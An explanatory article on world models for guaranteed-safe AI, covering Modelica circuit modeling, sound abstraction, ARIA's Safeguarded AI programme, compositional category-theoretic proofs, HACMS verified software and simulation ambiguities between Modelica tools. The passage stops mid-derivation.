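# What engineering modeling languages teach about world models for guaranteed-safe AI

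## World models in guaranteed-safe AI, and how engineers compose physical models

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for making AI systems safe by proof as well as by testing. Developers would write a mathematical description of an AI system's environment, specify which effects on that environment are acceptable, and deploy the system only after a checking procedure had shown that its actions would have only acceptable effects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and the definition.

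World models, or descriptions of a system's surroundings, have a long history outside AI. For decades engineers have modeled cars, robots and power plants by describing each part mathematically and connecting the descriptions. They use languages such as Modelica, under development since 1996, to describe how physical parts behave, and SysML, the Systems Modeling Language, to describe what a system consists of and what it has to do. Their experience with such languages bears on a practical problem for guaranteed-safe AI, which is how far people can trust a conclusion about a large model assembled from small ones.

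### The three parts of a safety guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the point that testing can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Trial statistics have a similar weakness. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only under the conditions of the trial. Those conditions would change if human drivers got used to such cars and started to drive more aggressively around them.

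The alternative has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model, and it must supply evidence. At best, the evidence is a proof certificate. Finding one may be very hard, but a small trusted program can check it, and a few hundred lines of code are enough for that program, according to the paper. Weaker evidence also counts, such as a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges as computation grows.

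Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a program's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, it can check whether a program that recommends drug doses ever outputs a number above some maximum. It needs a model of the patient to verify outcomes, such as whether the dose harms the patient.

An appendix to the paper gives the definition in symbols. A policy π, which stands for the AI system, maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model is a function

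m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

where S is the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets, so for each state and action the model returns a set of distributions over the next observation and the next state. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set.

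These formulas do not include the real world. A proof about π and m shows how the system behaves inside the model, which the verifier takes as given. A clause in the verbal definition connects the model to reality by stating that the model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too many. The other two clauses, which require a specification that encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk and a quantitative guarantee, are easier to check.

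Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a model of only what is "relevant", so the necessary detail depends on the specification and on where the system operates. For example, they say that the world model for an AI system that translates programs from one language to another consists of constraints on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do. For a system that designs interventions to stabilize the climate, it is a model of the climate.

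### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. At level 0 there is no world model, and assumptions about the world are unstated in the training data and code. Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator, so nobody can inspect the reasons for its predictions. At level 2, machine learning generates probabilistic causal models, which specify which quantities influence others and with what probability. People test the generator by checking that it gives enough credence to human-written models, such as those in the scientific literature. Level 3 also uses causal models, possibly machine-made, but human experts audit them in full.

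Level 4 requires a formal proof that the world model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws. A sound abstraction is a simpler model that allows every behavior the detailed system can show, so a proof of safety for the simpler model also applies to the detailed system. Level 5, like level 0, has no world model, but for the opposite reason. Its specification must hold in every possible world, so it makes no assumptions about the actual world that could be wrong.

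The paper puts world models that engineers write by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5 on this scale. That rating seems generous, because experts can audit a hand-written model, which is the test for level 3, but writing it by hand does not supply a proof grounded in physical law. For systems that deal with human users or the world economy, the paper concedes that people may not be able to write the model by hand, so machines would have to learn or write it.

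The main obstacle to level 4 is the computation needed to produce and verify such models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest reducing this computation by composing models, just as science treats fluids as made of molecules, molecules of atoms, and atoms of elementary particles. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a language for world models of this kind. Engineers already compose models routinely at a smaller scale, and a circuit with three working parts shows how.

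### A circuit in Modelica

Modelica is an equation-based language. A model consists of equations relating quantities, and a tool determines which quantities to compute from which others. The Modelica Association's *Modelica Language Specification* (2026), which defines the current version, 3.7, describes the language as suited to models with more than a hundred thousand equations.

A submodel is a model of one part, written so that others can connect to it. Its interface consists of the variables through which it connects to other submodels and the rules those variables obey. For an electrical part, the interface is a pin with a voltage and a current. The circuit below has a voltage source that steps from 0 to 24 volts after half a second, a 100-ohm resistor and a 0.001-farad capacitor. The parts are shortened from Michael Tiller's online guide Modelica by Example.

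```
connector Pin
  Real v;          // voltage
  flow Real i;     // current into the part
end Pin;

partial model TwoPin
  Pin p, n;
  Real v = p.v - n.v;
  Real i = p.i;
equation
  p.i + n.i = 0;
end TwoPin;

model Resistor
  extends TwoPin;
  parameter Real R;
equation
  v = i*R;
end Resistor;

model Capacitor
  extends TwoPin;
  parameter Real C;
equation
  C*der(v) = i;
end Capacitor;

model StepVoltage
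  extends TwoPin;
  parameter Real V0, Vf, stepTime;
equation
  v = if time >= stepTime then Vf else V0;
end StepVoltage;

model Ground
  Pin p;
equation
  p.v = 0;
end Ground;

model Circuit
  StepVoltage source(V0=0, Vf=24, stepTime=0.5);
  Resistor resistor(R=100);
  Capacitor capacitor(C=1e-3, v(fixed=true, start=0));
  Ground ground;
equation
  connect(source.p, resistor.p);
  connect(resistor.n, capacitor.p);
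  connect(capacitor.n, ground.p);
  connect(source.n, ground.p);
end Circuit;
```

The line `extends TwoPin` brings in what all two-pin parts share, and each part then adds its own law. The resistor adds Ohm's law. The capacitor adds the rule that the current equals the capacitance times the rate of change of the voltage, which is written `der(v)` in Modelica. No part's definition refers to any other part. The ground only sets the point where the voltage is zero.

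The four `connect` lines do the composing, by a rule set out in the Modelica Association's *Chapter 9 Connectors and Connections*. The tool gathers pins that touch into sets, which here correspond to the three junctions of the circuit. Within each set it makes the ordinary variables equal, and it makes the variables with the prefix `flow` sum to zero. The junction between resistor and capacitor gives

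resistor.n.v = capacitor.p.v
resistor.n.i + capacitor.p.i = 0

The first equation gives the junction a single voltage. The second is Kirchhoff's current law, so the current that flows out of the resistor flows into the capacitor. Currents count as positive when they flow into a part. If a part is a composite, the currents at its outer pins take a minus sign in the equations inside it, so that the sums are correct at both levels. An unconnected pin is given a current of zero. Elmqvist, Mattsson and Otter, in *Modelica*, apply the same two rules to flow rates in pipes and to forces and torques in machines.

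Further rules catch some bad connections. The variables of two connectors must match in name, so an electrical pin cannot be connected to a rotating shaft. The Modelica Association's *Modelica Language Specification 3.6* (2023) also requires an ordinary physical connector to have as many flow variables as potential variables (those, like voltage, that a connection sets equal). This helps keep the number of equations equal to the number of unknowns. The circuit has twenty unknowns, six for each of the three two-pin parts and two for the ground. It also has twenty equations, thirteen from the parts and seven from the junctions.

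Modelica's term for turning the hierarchy of parts into one such list is flattening. The result is a system of differential and algebraic equations, in general form

0 = f(ẋ, x, y, u)

where x holds the unknowns whose rates of change ẋ appear in the equations, y the other unknowns and u any inputs from outside. Here x is the capacitor's voltage alone. One of the twenty equations contains a rate of change, and the other nineteen are algebraic.

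A tool cannot simply start computing from such a list. Clauss, Elmqvist and colleagues (2002), in *Mixed Domain Modeling in Modelica*, describe the work that comes first. The tool sorts the equations so that it can solve them in order, and it substitutes variables to shrink the problem. For this circuit, almost everything drops out and one equation is left:

dv/dt = (s − v) / RC

where v is the capacitor's voltage, s the source's voltage and RC, resistance times capacitance, a tenth of a second. In a model of an industrial robot, the same kind of processing cut 5,963 unknowns to 932.

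Other connections are harder to process. If a second capacitor is connected in parallel with the first, the equations contain the rates of change of both voltages, but the wires force the voltages to be equal, so they cannot have independent starting values. The tool has to detect this constraint, differentiate it to find how the current divides, keep one voltage as the state of the system, and find consistent starting values. Clauss and colleagues give the example of two rigidly joined rotating bodies, where the tool has to differentiate the constraint twice. They knew of no reliable way to solve nonlinear systems of that sort numerically without first transforming the equations.

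Engineers used to do these transformations by hand, and many block-diagram tools still assumed they would when Elmqvist and colleagues wrote. A block has fixed inputs and outputs. In their block diagram of a motor that drives a load through a gearbox, the gearbox is no longer visible, and the two inertias have merged into a single coefficient. Equations avoid this because they don't fix which variables are inputs and which are outputs. For example, engineers can use Ohm's law to calculate current from voltage or voltage from current. Peter Fritzson of Linköping University argues that this lets them use the same part in more than one design without rewriting it.

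The semantics of a modeling language determines which behaviors a model text stands for. Modelica's semantics extends only to the equations. The Modelica Association's *Modelica Language Specification version 3.7-dev* "does not define how to simulate a model"; it says that the result should satisfy the equations as well as possible, and that a model can pass every check on its form and still fail to start. This leaves room for tool dependence, where results depend on the software that runs the model as well as on the model text. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues warn in *Towards the separate compilation of Modelica* that tools often flatten a model, taking its hierarchy apart, before they analyze it, which undermines the language's ability to scale to extremely large models. This matters for world models, which would have to be even larger.

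A SysML model of the circuit would contain a block for the whole, blocks for the parts, ports through which the parts connect, and requirements, such as a limit on the capacitor's voltage, linked to the parts that must meet them. An engineer can use it to find a requirement that no part meets, or an interface that two teams understand differently. Engineers often describe behavior over time in another language. Webel's *Export to Modelica and execution of the SysML/SysPhS block Circuit*, a consultancy's tutorial, shows a circuit drawn in SysML and the Modelica text that a tool generates from it, including the `connect` lines. SysML diagrams were long ambiguous, which the second version of the language set out to fix.

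### One run and all runs

Suppose the capacitor is rated for 25 volts, and the safety specification requires that its voltage never exceed that. To simulate the model, the tool starts at zero volts and solves the equation forward in time. A tenth of a second after the source steps up, the capacitor is at about 15.2 volts. After half a second it is at 23.8, and it then approaches 24, so it stays below the limit.

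It holds in that run, which used one starting voltage, one resistance and one pattern of source voltage. If the source can instead deliver anything between 0 and 24 volts, in any pattern, and the resistance can be anywhere between 95 and 105 ohms, the model becomes nondeterministic, meaning that it allows a set of possible behaviors without giving them probabilities. The set is infinite, so even a million simulations would leave almost all of it untested.

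Verification covers the whole set at once. Because s is never more than 24, the difference s − v is negative whenever v is above 24, so the voltage falls whatever the resistance. A run that starts at or below 24 volts therefore can't rise above 24, let alone 25. This argument is a small proof certificate, which anyone can check by finding the sign of one expression.

Dalrymple and colleagues want nondeterminism mainly for modeling people. They doubt that a model of human behavior can be both readable and highly accurate, so they propose that the world model list a set of possible behaviors for each person and that the verifier check the specification against every one. A wider set makes the assumption safer but makes it harder for any useful system to pass. Modelica's designers instead excluded nondeterminism. A simulation needs one definite value for every unknown, and Clauss and colleagues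 explain that the tool reports an error when several events happen at the same instant and the equations don't define their order. A Modelica model can therefore supply the equations of a world model, but someone has to add the ranges of possible behavior.

For anything much larger than this circuit, direct algebra soon becomes impractical, and a verifier may need to work on a simplified model. This is where sound abstraction comes in. Dalrymple and colleagues write the condition as

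f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

which reads from left to right. Here f moves the detailed system forward one step, a translates a detailed state into the abstract states that describe it, and g moves the abstract model forward one step. On the left, the system takes a real step and the translation follows. On the right, the translation comes first and the abstract model takes the step. The sign ⪯ requires that everything on the left be among the things the right-hand side allows.

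With the source fixed at 24 volts and steps of a twentieth of a second, the circuit can be modeled with three abstract states: low (under 12 volts), high (12 to 24) and over (above 24). In one step, 0 volts becomes 9.4, which is low, and 11 volts becomes 16.1, which is high, so g has to let low lead to either low or high. High leads only to high. (The paper's g returns probabilities, but sets of possible next states are enough for this example.) No path from low or high reaches over, and since the model includes everything the circuit's equation can do, the equation cannot reach over from those states either. If g sent low only to low, the model would be simpler but unsound, because it would omit the step from 11 volts to 16.1. A sound abstraction can also be useless. For example, a single state for 20 to 30 volts would mix safe and unsafe voltages, so the verifier could conclude nothing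 from it.

### Where the circuit and its model part ways

All of these proofs are about equations, so whether a real capacitor stays under 25 volts also depends on how well the equations fit it.

Physical equations fit reality only within limits. A model's validity domain is the range of conditions in which it has been shown to match reality well enough for a stated purpose. The capacitor's equation, with its constant C, may describe a real component very well up to the rated voltage, but far above it the insulating layer breaks down and the equation no longer applies. The Modelica text above doesn't mark that boundary, so a simulation at 2,000 volts produces a curve as smooth as one at 24 volts unless the modeler has added an explicit check. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for world models that represent their own domain of applicability. For models built on the laws of physics, they also put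 the boundary into the specification, so that the verifier must prove that the system never leaves the domain. In this example, the 25-volt limit happens to keep the capacitor within its domain.

An unmodeled phenomenon affects the real outcome but has no counterpart in the model. Suppose the real circuit also contains a large 10-henry coil in series with the resistor. A coil opposes changes in current, so current keeps flowing into the capacitor after it reaches 24 volts, and the voltage peaks at about 27.9 volts. The capacitor exceeds its limit even though the proof contains no mistake. Ordinary wiring also has inductance, but millions of times less, and in this circuit anything below 2.5 henries causes no overshoot. Leaving inductance out of the model is therefore harmless with ordinary wiring but breaks the guarantee when the coil is present. The model text is identical in both cases,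 so reading it can't establish whether the model satisfies the clause requiring every relevant effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest discounting the guarantee to account for errors of this sort. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a property proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%. The calculation needs a value for ε, and it is hard to see how to estimate one for a coil that nobody thought of.

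They also recommend a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether observations still fit the model assumed in the proof, together with a backup system that can bring things to a safe state. The circuit's monitor would only need a voltmeter. In the model, a voltage that starts at or below 24 volts never reaches 24.1, so a reading of 24.1 would show that the model no longer fits. With the coil in place, the monitor and the backup would then have a little over a hundredth of a second to act before the voltage reached the 25-volt limit.

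## The Safeguarded AI programme's language for world models

A Modelica model gives a tool one system of equations to solve. A world model for guaranteed-safe AI would also have to describe chance, human choices and other software, and people would have to be able to prove properties of the whole model. The most concrete attempt to develop a language for such models is Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the budget as £59 million. The programme's first director was David "davidad" Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

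### What existing tools lacked

The idea predates the programme. In *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, a research vision for the Topos Institute, which works on applied category theory, davidad and Lynch (2023) complained that the best models of many complex systems are defined only by the custom code that runs them. This makes it hard to reason about how a model behaves on inputs it hasn't been run on. Their example is a model with more than 100,000 lines of Python and no clear mathematical specification. A model defined only by its code is the most extreme case of tool dependence.

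They wanted a precise statement of the full model so that people could check approximate methods against it. They did not expect a better language to make hard problems solvable.

They also complained that each discipline has its own mathematics and software, and that outsiders can't read the assumptions behind them. Their example, a hydraulic system that combines fluids with rigid bodies, is weak because Modelica's connection rules already cover both pipes and machines. Modelica helps less with other items on their list. One is nondeterminism, which they illustrate with a chess opponent whose state of mind nobody can sensibly describe with probabilities. Another is imprecise probability, where people know only that a probability lies in some range.

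davidad and Lynch expected to need several formalisms with exact translations between them, and thought that the work could occupy a large community for decades. ARIA's programme began in mid-2024 and ends in 2027.

### What ARIA asked for

In April 2024 ARIA invited researchers to work on the theory of the language. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), lists the kinds of model that the language should be able to express. Many of these come from research communities that rarely read each other's work. Modeling a vaccine depot (not ARIA's example) would require at least five of the listed kinds.

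| Kind of model | What it describes | In the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Petri net | items that move between places when certain conditions hold | boxes going from truck to cold store |
| Differential equation | quantities that change continuously | the temperature of the cold store |
| Markov process | random changes whose chances depend only on the present state | a compressor that fails and gets repaired |
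| Hybrid system | continuous change with sudden switches | a thermostat that turns the compressor on and off |
| Probabilistic program | a program that makes random draws | a forecast of next week's orders |

ARIA counts large language models among the probabilistic programs, since they produce text by repeated random draws.

The language also had to combine different kinds of uncertainty: stochasticity (chance with known probabilities), nondeterminism, and partiality (a process may return no result). To combine chance with nondeterminism, ARIA suggested credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions. Suppose the depot's managers know only that the compressor's chance of failing in a given month is between 1 and 3 percent. The credal set then contains every distribution with a chance of failure in that range, and a proof has to hold for all of them. Partiality could help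 with the capacitor from the previous section, because its model could be written to return no result above the rated voltage.

ARIA wanted people to be able to compose models in three ways. The first joins alternative modes of one system, with rules for switching between them, as when the depot switches from mains power to a generator. The second places systems side by side and requires their models to match at a shared boundary. For example, the models of the cold store and the room around it must use the same value for the heat passing between them. Modelica's `connect` is an example of this second way. The third lets one system's behavior set the parameters of another, as the weather sets how fast the store warms up.

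Users would also need to state and prove how two models relate, for example that one is a sound abstraction of the other or that they never differ by more than some bound. Small edits to a model should require only small repairs to a proof. If the depot buys a new compressor, engineers should have to redo only the parts of the proof that depend on it.

For the first year, ARIA offered up to £3.5 million and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. The theorists were to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. ARIA hoped for an effect like that of Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which led to the database language SQL. In June 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed 22 funded theory projects.

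The most ambitious goal was a single composite model of all the processes critical for protecting humanity from catastrophe. A global network of AI systems would use it to define what counts as safe. Each system would prevent any other AI system, inside or outside the network, from taking actions whose catastrophic risk exceeded a limit set by society. The network would also work against climate change and pandemics. A Modelica model with a hundred thousand equations is small by comparison, and critics doubt that anyone can build the composite model.

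### Interfaces and wiring patterns

The programme bet on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them and how those maps combine. Nora Ammann, who succeeded davidad as director, explains why in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026. She writes that circuits, Petri nets and the syntax trees of programs are all diagrams in the categorical sense, meaning collections of objects related under specific rules. One theory of diagrams might therefore cover them all.

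With ARIA's funding, Libkind and Myers (2025) worked out a general version of that theory in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*. It begins with open systems, which are systems that others can connect to. Each has an interface, which is a mathematical object separate from the system itself. The interface of the resistor in the Modelica circuit consists of its two pins. The theory assumes that a system affects its surroundings only through its interface.

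The wiring then becomes an object too. If someone deletes the source, resistor, capacitor and ground from the Modelica circuit and keeps the four `connect` lines, what remains is a pattern with four empty places, and any parts with the right pins will fit into them. A pattern w that takes systems with interfaces I₁ to Iₙ and yields one system with interface J acts as a function

S(w) : S(I₁) × … × S(Iₙ) → S(J)

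where S(I) is the set of all systems with interface I. A collection of patterns that can be nested inside one another is an operad, hence the "operadic" in the title. Filling a pattern in stages has to give the same system as filling it all at once. An engineer can therefore assemble an amplifier from components, use it as one part of a radio, and be sure of getting the same radio as someone who wired up every component individually. In Modelica, the minus signs on the outer pins of a composite part serve the same purpose.

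The meaning of "wiring" depends on the systems. Libkind and Myers treat differential equations that feed outputs into inputs, Petri nets joined at shared places, and models that share variables without labeling them as inputs or outputs. Modelica's connections are closest to variable sharing.

The word "double" refers to a second kind of arrow, a map that compares systems instead of plugging them together. Such a map can express that one model is a coarser version of another, as the translation of voltages into low, high and over did in the previous section. If two parts each have an abstraction, and the abstractions fit together at the interface, wiring the abstractions together gives an abstraction of the combined system. A verifier could then work with the small models without building the large one.

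Libkind and Myers point out that often only some of a system's behavior follows from its parts. A microphone, an amplifier and a loudspeaker can each be stable on their own but howl together when the loudspeaker's sound feeds back into the microphone. Each property therefore needs its own theorem about when composition preserves it.

### Composing proofs of stability

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), also supported by ARIA, proves such a theorem for stability. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which the paper traces to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, gives each part a contract that its outputs will satisfy a guarantee if its inputs satisfy an assumption.

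In the simplest version, each part has a set of safe states, and an engineer proves two things about it. From a safe state, any input that satisfies the part's assumption leads to another safe state, and in a safe state the output satisfies the part's guarantee. To connect several parts, the engineer only has to check that, given the wiring, their guarantees and any assumptions about the outside world together imply every part's own assumption. Two parts can rely on each other without making the argument circular, because outputs depend on the present state and inputs affect only the next one, so the argument proceeds one step at a time.

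Stability is a matter of degree, so it needs numbers in place of yes and no. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the resting state and positive elsewhere, and that shrinks over time except as far as inputs push it up. Written φ, it satisfies

dφ/dt ≤ α(input) − κ(φ)

where α measures the size of the input and κ grows with φ. Finding such a φ proves that small inputs cause only small deviations, at least near the resting state, and that the deviations die away when the inputs stop. Nobody has to solve the equations.

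Two copies of the circuit from the previous section show how these certificates combine. An amplifier reads the first capacitor's voltage v₁ without drawing current and supplies half of it to the second circuit. With time measured in units of RC, the equations are

dv₁/dt = s − v₁
dv₂/dt = v₁/2 − v₂

Take φ₁ = v₁² and φ₂ = v₂², which are proportional to the energy in the two capacitors. Because 2v₁s is never more than v₁² + s², and similarly for the second circuit,

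dφ₁/dt ≤ s² − φ₁
dφ₂/dt ≤ v₁²/4 − φ₂

The term v₁²/4 is the push that the second circuit receives from the first, and it equals φ₁/4. Adding the two lines gives, for the total φ = φ₁ + φ₂,

dφ/dt ≤ s² − ¾φ

so the pair is stable as well. The connection has used up a quarter of the first circuit's decay and left three quarters. Capucci and Myers call the amount used up slack, and the whole keeps its certificate as long as some decay remains. (Their own example of two systems in series prints the first system's assumption at the point where the argument needs the second's.)

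This check can fail even when the system is stable. If the amplifier doubles v₁ instead of halving it, the connection adds 4φ₁, which is more than the first circuit loses, so the sum no longer proves stability. Choosing φ₂ = v₂²/16 brings the added term back to φ₁/4, and the proof works again. An engineer may therefore have to adjust one part's certificate to suit its neighbor, which makes the method less modular.

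Composition also makes the guarantee less precise. If the source stays within 24 volts and both capacitors start empty, the first circuit's own certificate shows that v₁ stays within 24 volts. The combined certificate guarantees only that φ stays at or below 768, which would allow v₁ to reach 27.7 volts, above the capacitor's 25-volt rating.

Modelica's `connect` produces only equations, whereas here the wiring also carries proofs. But this theorem requires inputs to be distinguished from outputs, a choice Modelica deliberately leaves open. The example includes an amplifier so that influence runs one way. If wires joined the circuits directly, the second would draw current from the first, and the engineer would have to treat the pair as a loop. The framework allows loops, but loops also use up slack. Capucci and Myers leave the software for this to future work.

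None of this shows whether a submodel is true. If the real circuit contains the 10-henry coil from the previous section, the first circuit's certificate still passes every check, and the composite inherits the error. The theory's starting assumption can also fail. Two circuits in one box can warm each other through an interface that nobody declared.

### CatColab

CatColab, a web application that researchers at the Topos Institute work on, lets people build models on these principles. Ammann lists it among the works behind the programme. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) describes it as of July 2026. A user first writes a model, which declares what kinds of things there are. An instance fills in the model, and an analysis turns a model or an instance into a program. For a database, the model is the list of tables and columns, the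 instance is the data, and the analysis writes the SQL commands that create and fill the tables.

Cuffaro connected CatColab to Decapodes, a package that simulates physics in continuous space, and took as a test case a model of plants and water on a dry slope. It has one submodel for the water w and one for the plant biomass n:

∂w/∂t = a − w − wn² + (flow downhill)
∂n/∂t = wn² − mn + (spread of plants)

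Here a is rainfall and m is the rate at which plants die. Gluing the submodels together makes them share w and n. The term wn² is the water that plants take up, so it is subtracted in the first equation and added in the second. The two terms match only because the modeler wrote them that way. Modelica's rule that flows sum to zero would enforce the balance at a connection if the modeler had declared the uptake as a flow.

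A first attempt in 2024 ran into trouble because CatColab could not yet glue instances together or handle instances whose operations take several inputs. The 2026 version could do both, but it did not type-check these instances, meaning that it stored the equations without checking that each operation receives the right kind of quantity. Cuffaro explains that the researchers did not yet understand the mathematics of such instances precisely. Tools for Modelica, an older language, routinely check types.

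### From physical systems to software

ARIA originally planned a broader programme, with a single £18 million machine learning grant to develop AI systems that would write world models and search for proofs. In November 2025 the agency announced that it would focus on the tools instead, and the £18 million went to them. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose AI had improved so quickly that specialized systems for using the tools no longer seemed the best investment.

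Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its work on cyber-physical applications, in which software controls or plans physical processes such as supply chains. ARIA says these applications were meant to show a much less risky way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat access. The plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers falsified. ARIA let the first-phase projects finish. In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

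Ammann adds a political reason, which is that the programme had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers", but timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The new aim is to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The plans for the language remain as broad as before, and Ammann's list of possible applications still includes epidemics and the climate. But as of May 2026, the reference definition had not yet been delivered.

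ARIA's argument for choosing software bears directly on world models. In its call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA argues that an attacker who can only send bits through wires can exploit only the behavior of code on hardware. The attack surface is therefore bounded, and people could in principle describe it completely, which they could not do for a pandemic. But ARIA gets this boundary partly by excluding social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels from its definition. By the estimate ARIA uses, "pure cyber" attacks account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the damage involves something outside the model.

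Parts of the world model are missing even inside the boundary. ARIA notes that a processor's instructions are typically specified only in a prose document of several hundred pages, and that its ambiguities surface when two implementations disagree.

The funded teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and in the last week they review the results and choose the next target. ARIA wants this independent testing because a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may omit real ways to attack the component.

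ARIA planned to spend £20 million on three to six teams of builders and one team of attackers. By November 2026 it was funding eight projects with £22 million. The projects' targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Under the original timetable, work began on September 1, so the first cycle would have ended in late October, but ARIA's programme page listed no results in November. A further round, announced in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, closed on October 31, with decisions due on November 30.

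### What HACMS proved about a helicopter

Ammann and the cybersecurity call both cite HACMS, a project on military vehicles by the US defense research agency DARPA, as evidence that verified software can withstand attack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the project. Kathleen Fisher is now ARIA's chief executive.

The aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two optional pilots. At the start, professional attackers had six weeks with the vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They could take over the quadcopter in flight. The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved that it is memory-safe, which rules out a large class of attacks. They also proved that it discards any malformed or unauthenticated message and that every valid message it receives eventually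 affects the motor controller. One of their tools combined the components' assume-guarantee contracts, using the kind of reasoning that Capucci and Myers generalize.

The main concern on the helicopter was isolating security-critical code from unverified code, such as a camera application. To do this, the researchers ran the mission software on seL4, a small operating-system core whose code has been proved to meet its specification. Attackers given full control of the unverified partition could not break out of it or disturb the helicopter in six weeks. The researchers later added code that keeps the helicopter inside a permitted area, and proved that code correct too.

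All of these proofs are about software. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct, and none of the proofs that Fisher and colleagues describe involves a model of the rotor, the airframe or the wind. The evidence that the helicopter still flew properly came from a safety pilot, who noticed no difference in its handling. The boundary code can meet its specification and the helicopter can still drift out of its zone, because staying inside also depends on position sensors, gusts and how quickly the aircraft can turn. When the researchers tested this with malware on board, the helicopter stayed in its zone.

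The amount of work the proofs took varied a great deal. seL4, an operating-system core, has about 10,000 lines of code, which took two person-years to design and write and eleven more to prove correct. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took three person-years in all. Fisher and colleagues suggest that seL4 took longer because it is harder to state what a correct operating-system core should do, and because such a core is not modular, whereas CompCert consists of more than ten independent passes that researchers could verify one at a time.

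CompCert also shows where errors can remain after a proof. When John Regehr and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs, they found bugs even in CompCert. Some were in its front end, which was then unverified, and others were in the hardware model that the proof assumed was correct.

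## One Modelica model that gives different answers

A proof about a Modelica model can be correct and still not describe what happens when someone runs the model. The specification leaves the method of simulation to the tool, and two equations are enough to show how much the tool then decides:

```
model TwoVariables
  Real x;
  Real y;
equation
  x + y = 1;
  der(x) - der(y) = 0.5;
end TwoVariables;
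```

The example comes from *Model Disambiguation Technology in MWORKS.Sysplorer*, a paper by Chen, Huang and colleagues for the September 2025 Modelica and FMI Conference. Most of them work for the company that makes Sysplorer, a Modelica tool. When they ran the model in a competing tool, Dymola 2024x, it started from x = 1 and y = 0. When they rewrote the first equation as y + x = 1, it started from x = 0 and y = 1.

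Both runs satisfy the equations. Since x and y always add up to 1, y falls exactly as fast as x rises, so der(y) = −der(x). Putting that into the second equation gives 2·der(x) = 0.5, so x rises by a quarter per second:

x(t) = x₀ + t/4
y(t) = 1 − x₀ − t/4

The equations determine everything except x₀, the starting value of x. Dymola set it to 1 in the first run and 0 in the second.

Suppose a safety specification requires x to stay at or below 0.9 for two seconds. The first run violates it immediately, and x ends at 1.5. In the second run, x reaches only 0.5, so the specification holds. An engineer who relied on simulation would accept or reject the same system depending on the order of the terms in a sum.

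Sysplorer has a similar weakness. Renaming y to u, with no other change, moved its starting point. This is a problem for proving things about models, because proofs consist largely of steps like renaming a variable or swapping two terms. If such a step can change what a model does, a proof about one version may not apply to a run of the other.

### Choices the model text leaves open

To simulate a model, a tool picks state variables, the quantities it carries forward from one moment to the next, and gives each a starting value. Here x and y depend on each other, so only one of them can be a state variable. Dymola picked y in the first version and x in the second. Neither x nor y had a starting value, so Dymola set the one it picked to the default of 0 and calculated the other from the first equation.

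Modelica lets modelers write a `start` value for a variable, but for most variables this is only a suggested initial value unless they also write `fixed=true`. Coic warns in the tutorial *Initialization* that many beginners get this wrong. The capacitor circuit in the first section doesn't have this problem because its code includes both `start` and `fixed=true`.

A tool may have to supply missing initial conditions even when the model gives some. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, two whole numbers satisfy y = x + 1 at the start. Ten times a second, the model adds 1 to x and then adds the new x to y. The model needs one more initial condition, and both Dymola and Sysplorer supplied a different one when the equation was rearranged as x = y − 1. If x starts at 0, y starts at 1, but if y starts at 0, x starts at −1. The two versions of y start 1 apart, and the gap grows by 1 with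 every update.

Even in the same tool, the same model text can give different answers under different settings. Documentation from the Modelica Association describes a Dymola option that fills in missing initial conditions by setting rates of change to zero. Suppose the circuit has a constant 24-volt source and the capacitor has no stated starting voltage. By default, the capacitor would start at 0 volts and charge up. With the option on, it would start at 24 volts and stay there.

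The choice of state variable can also matter when nothing is missing. Chen and colleagues give this model, where t is time:

der(x) + der(y) = 1
z = sin(x)² + 1
z = x + 2y + t
x = 0 at the start

They ran the model once with x as the state variable and once with y, and the results differed. They attribute this to a nonlinear equation that the tool has to solve if it uses y, but not if it uses x.

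Here, unlike in the earlier examples, the difference can't come from freedom in the model. Integrating the first equation and eliminating y and z gives

x + sin(x)² = 3t

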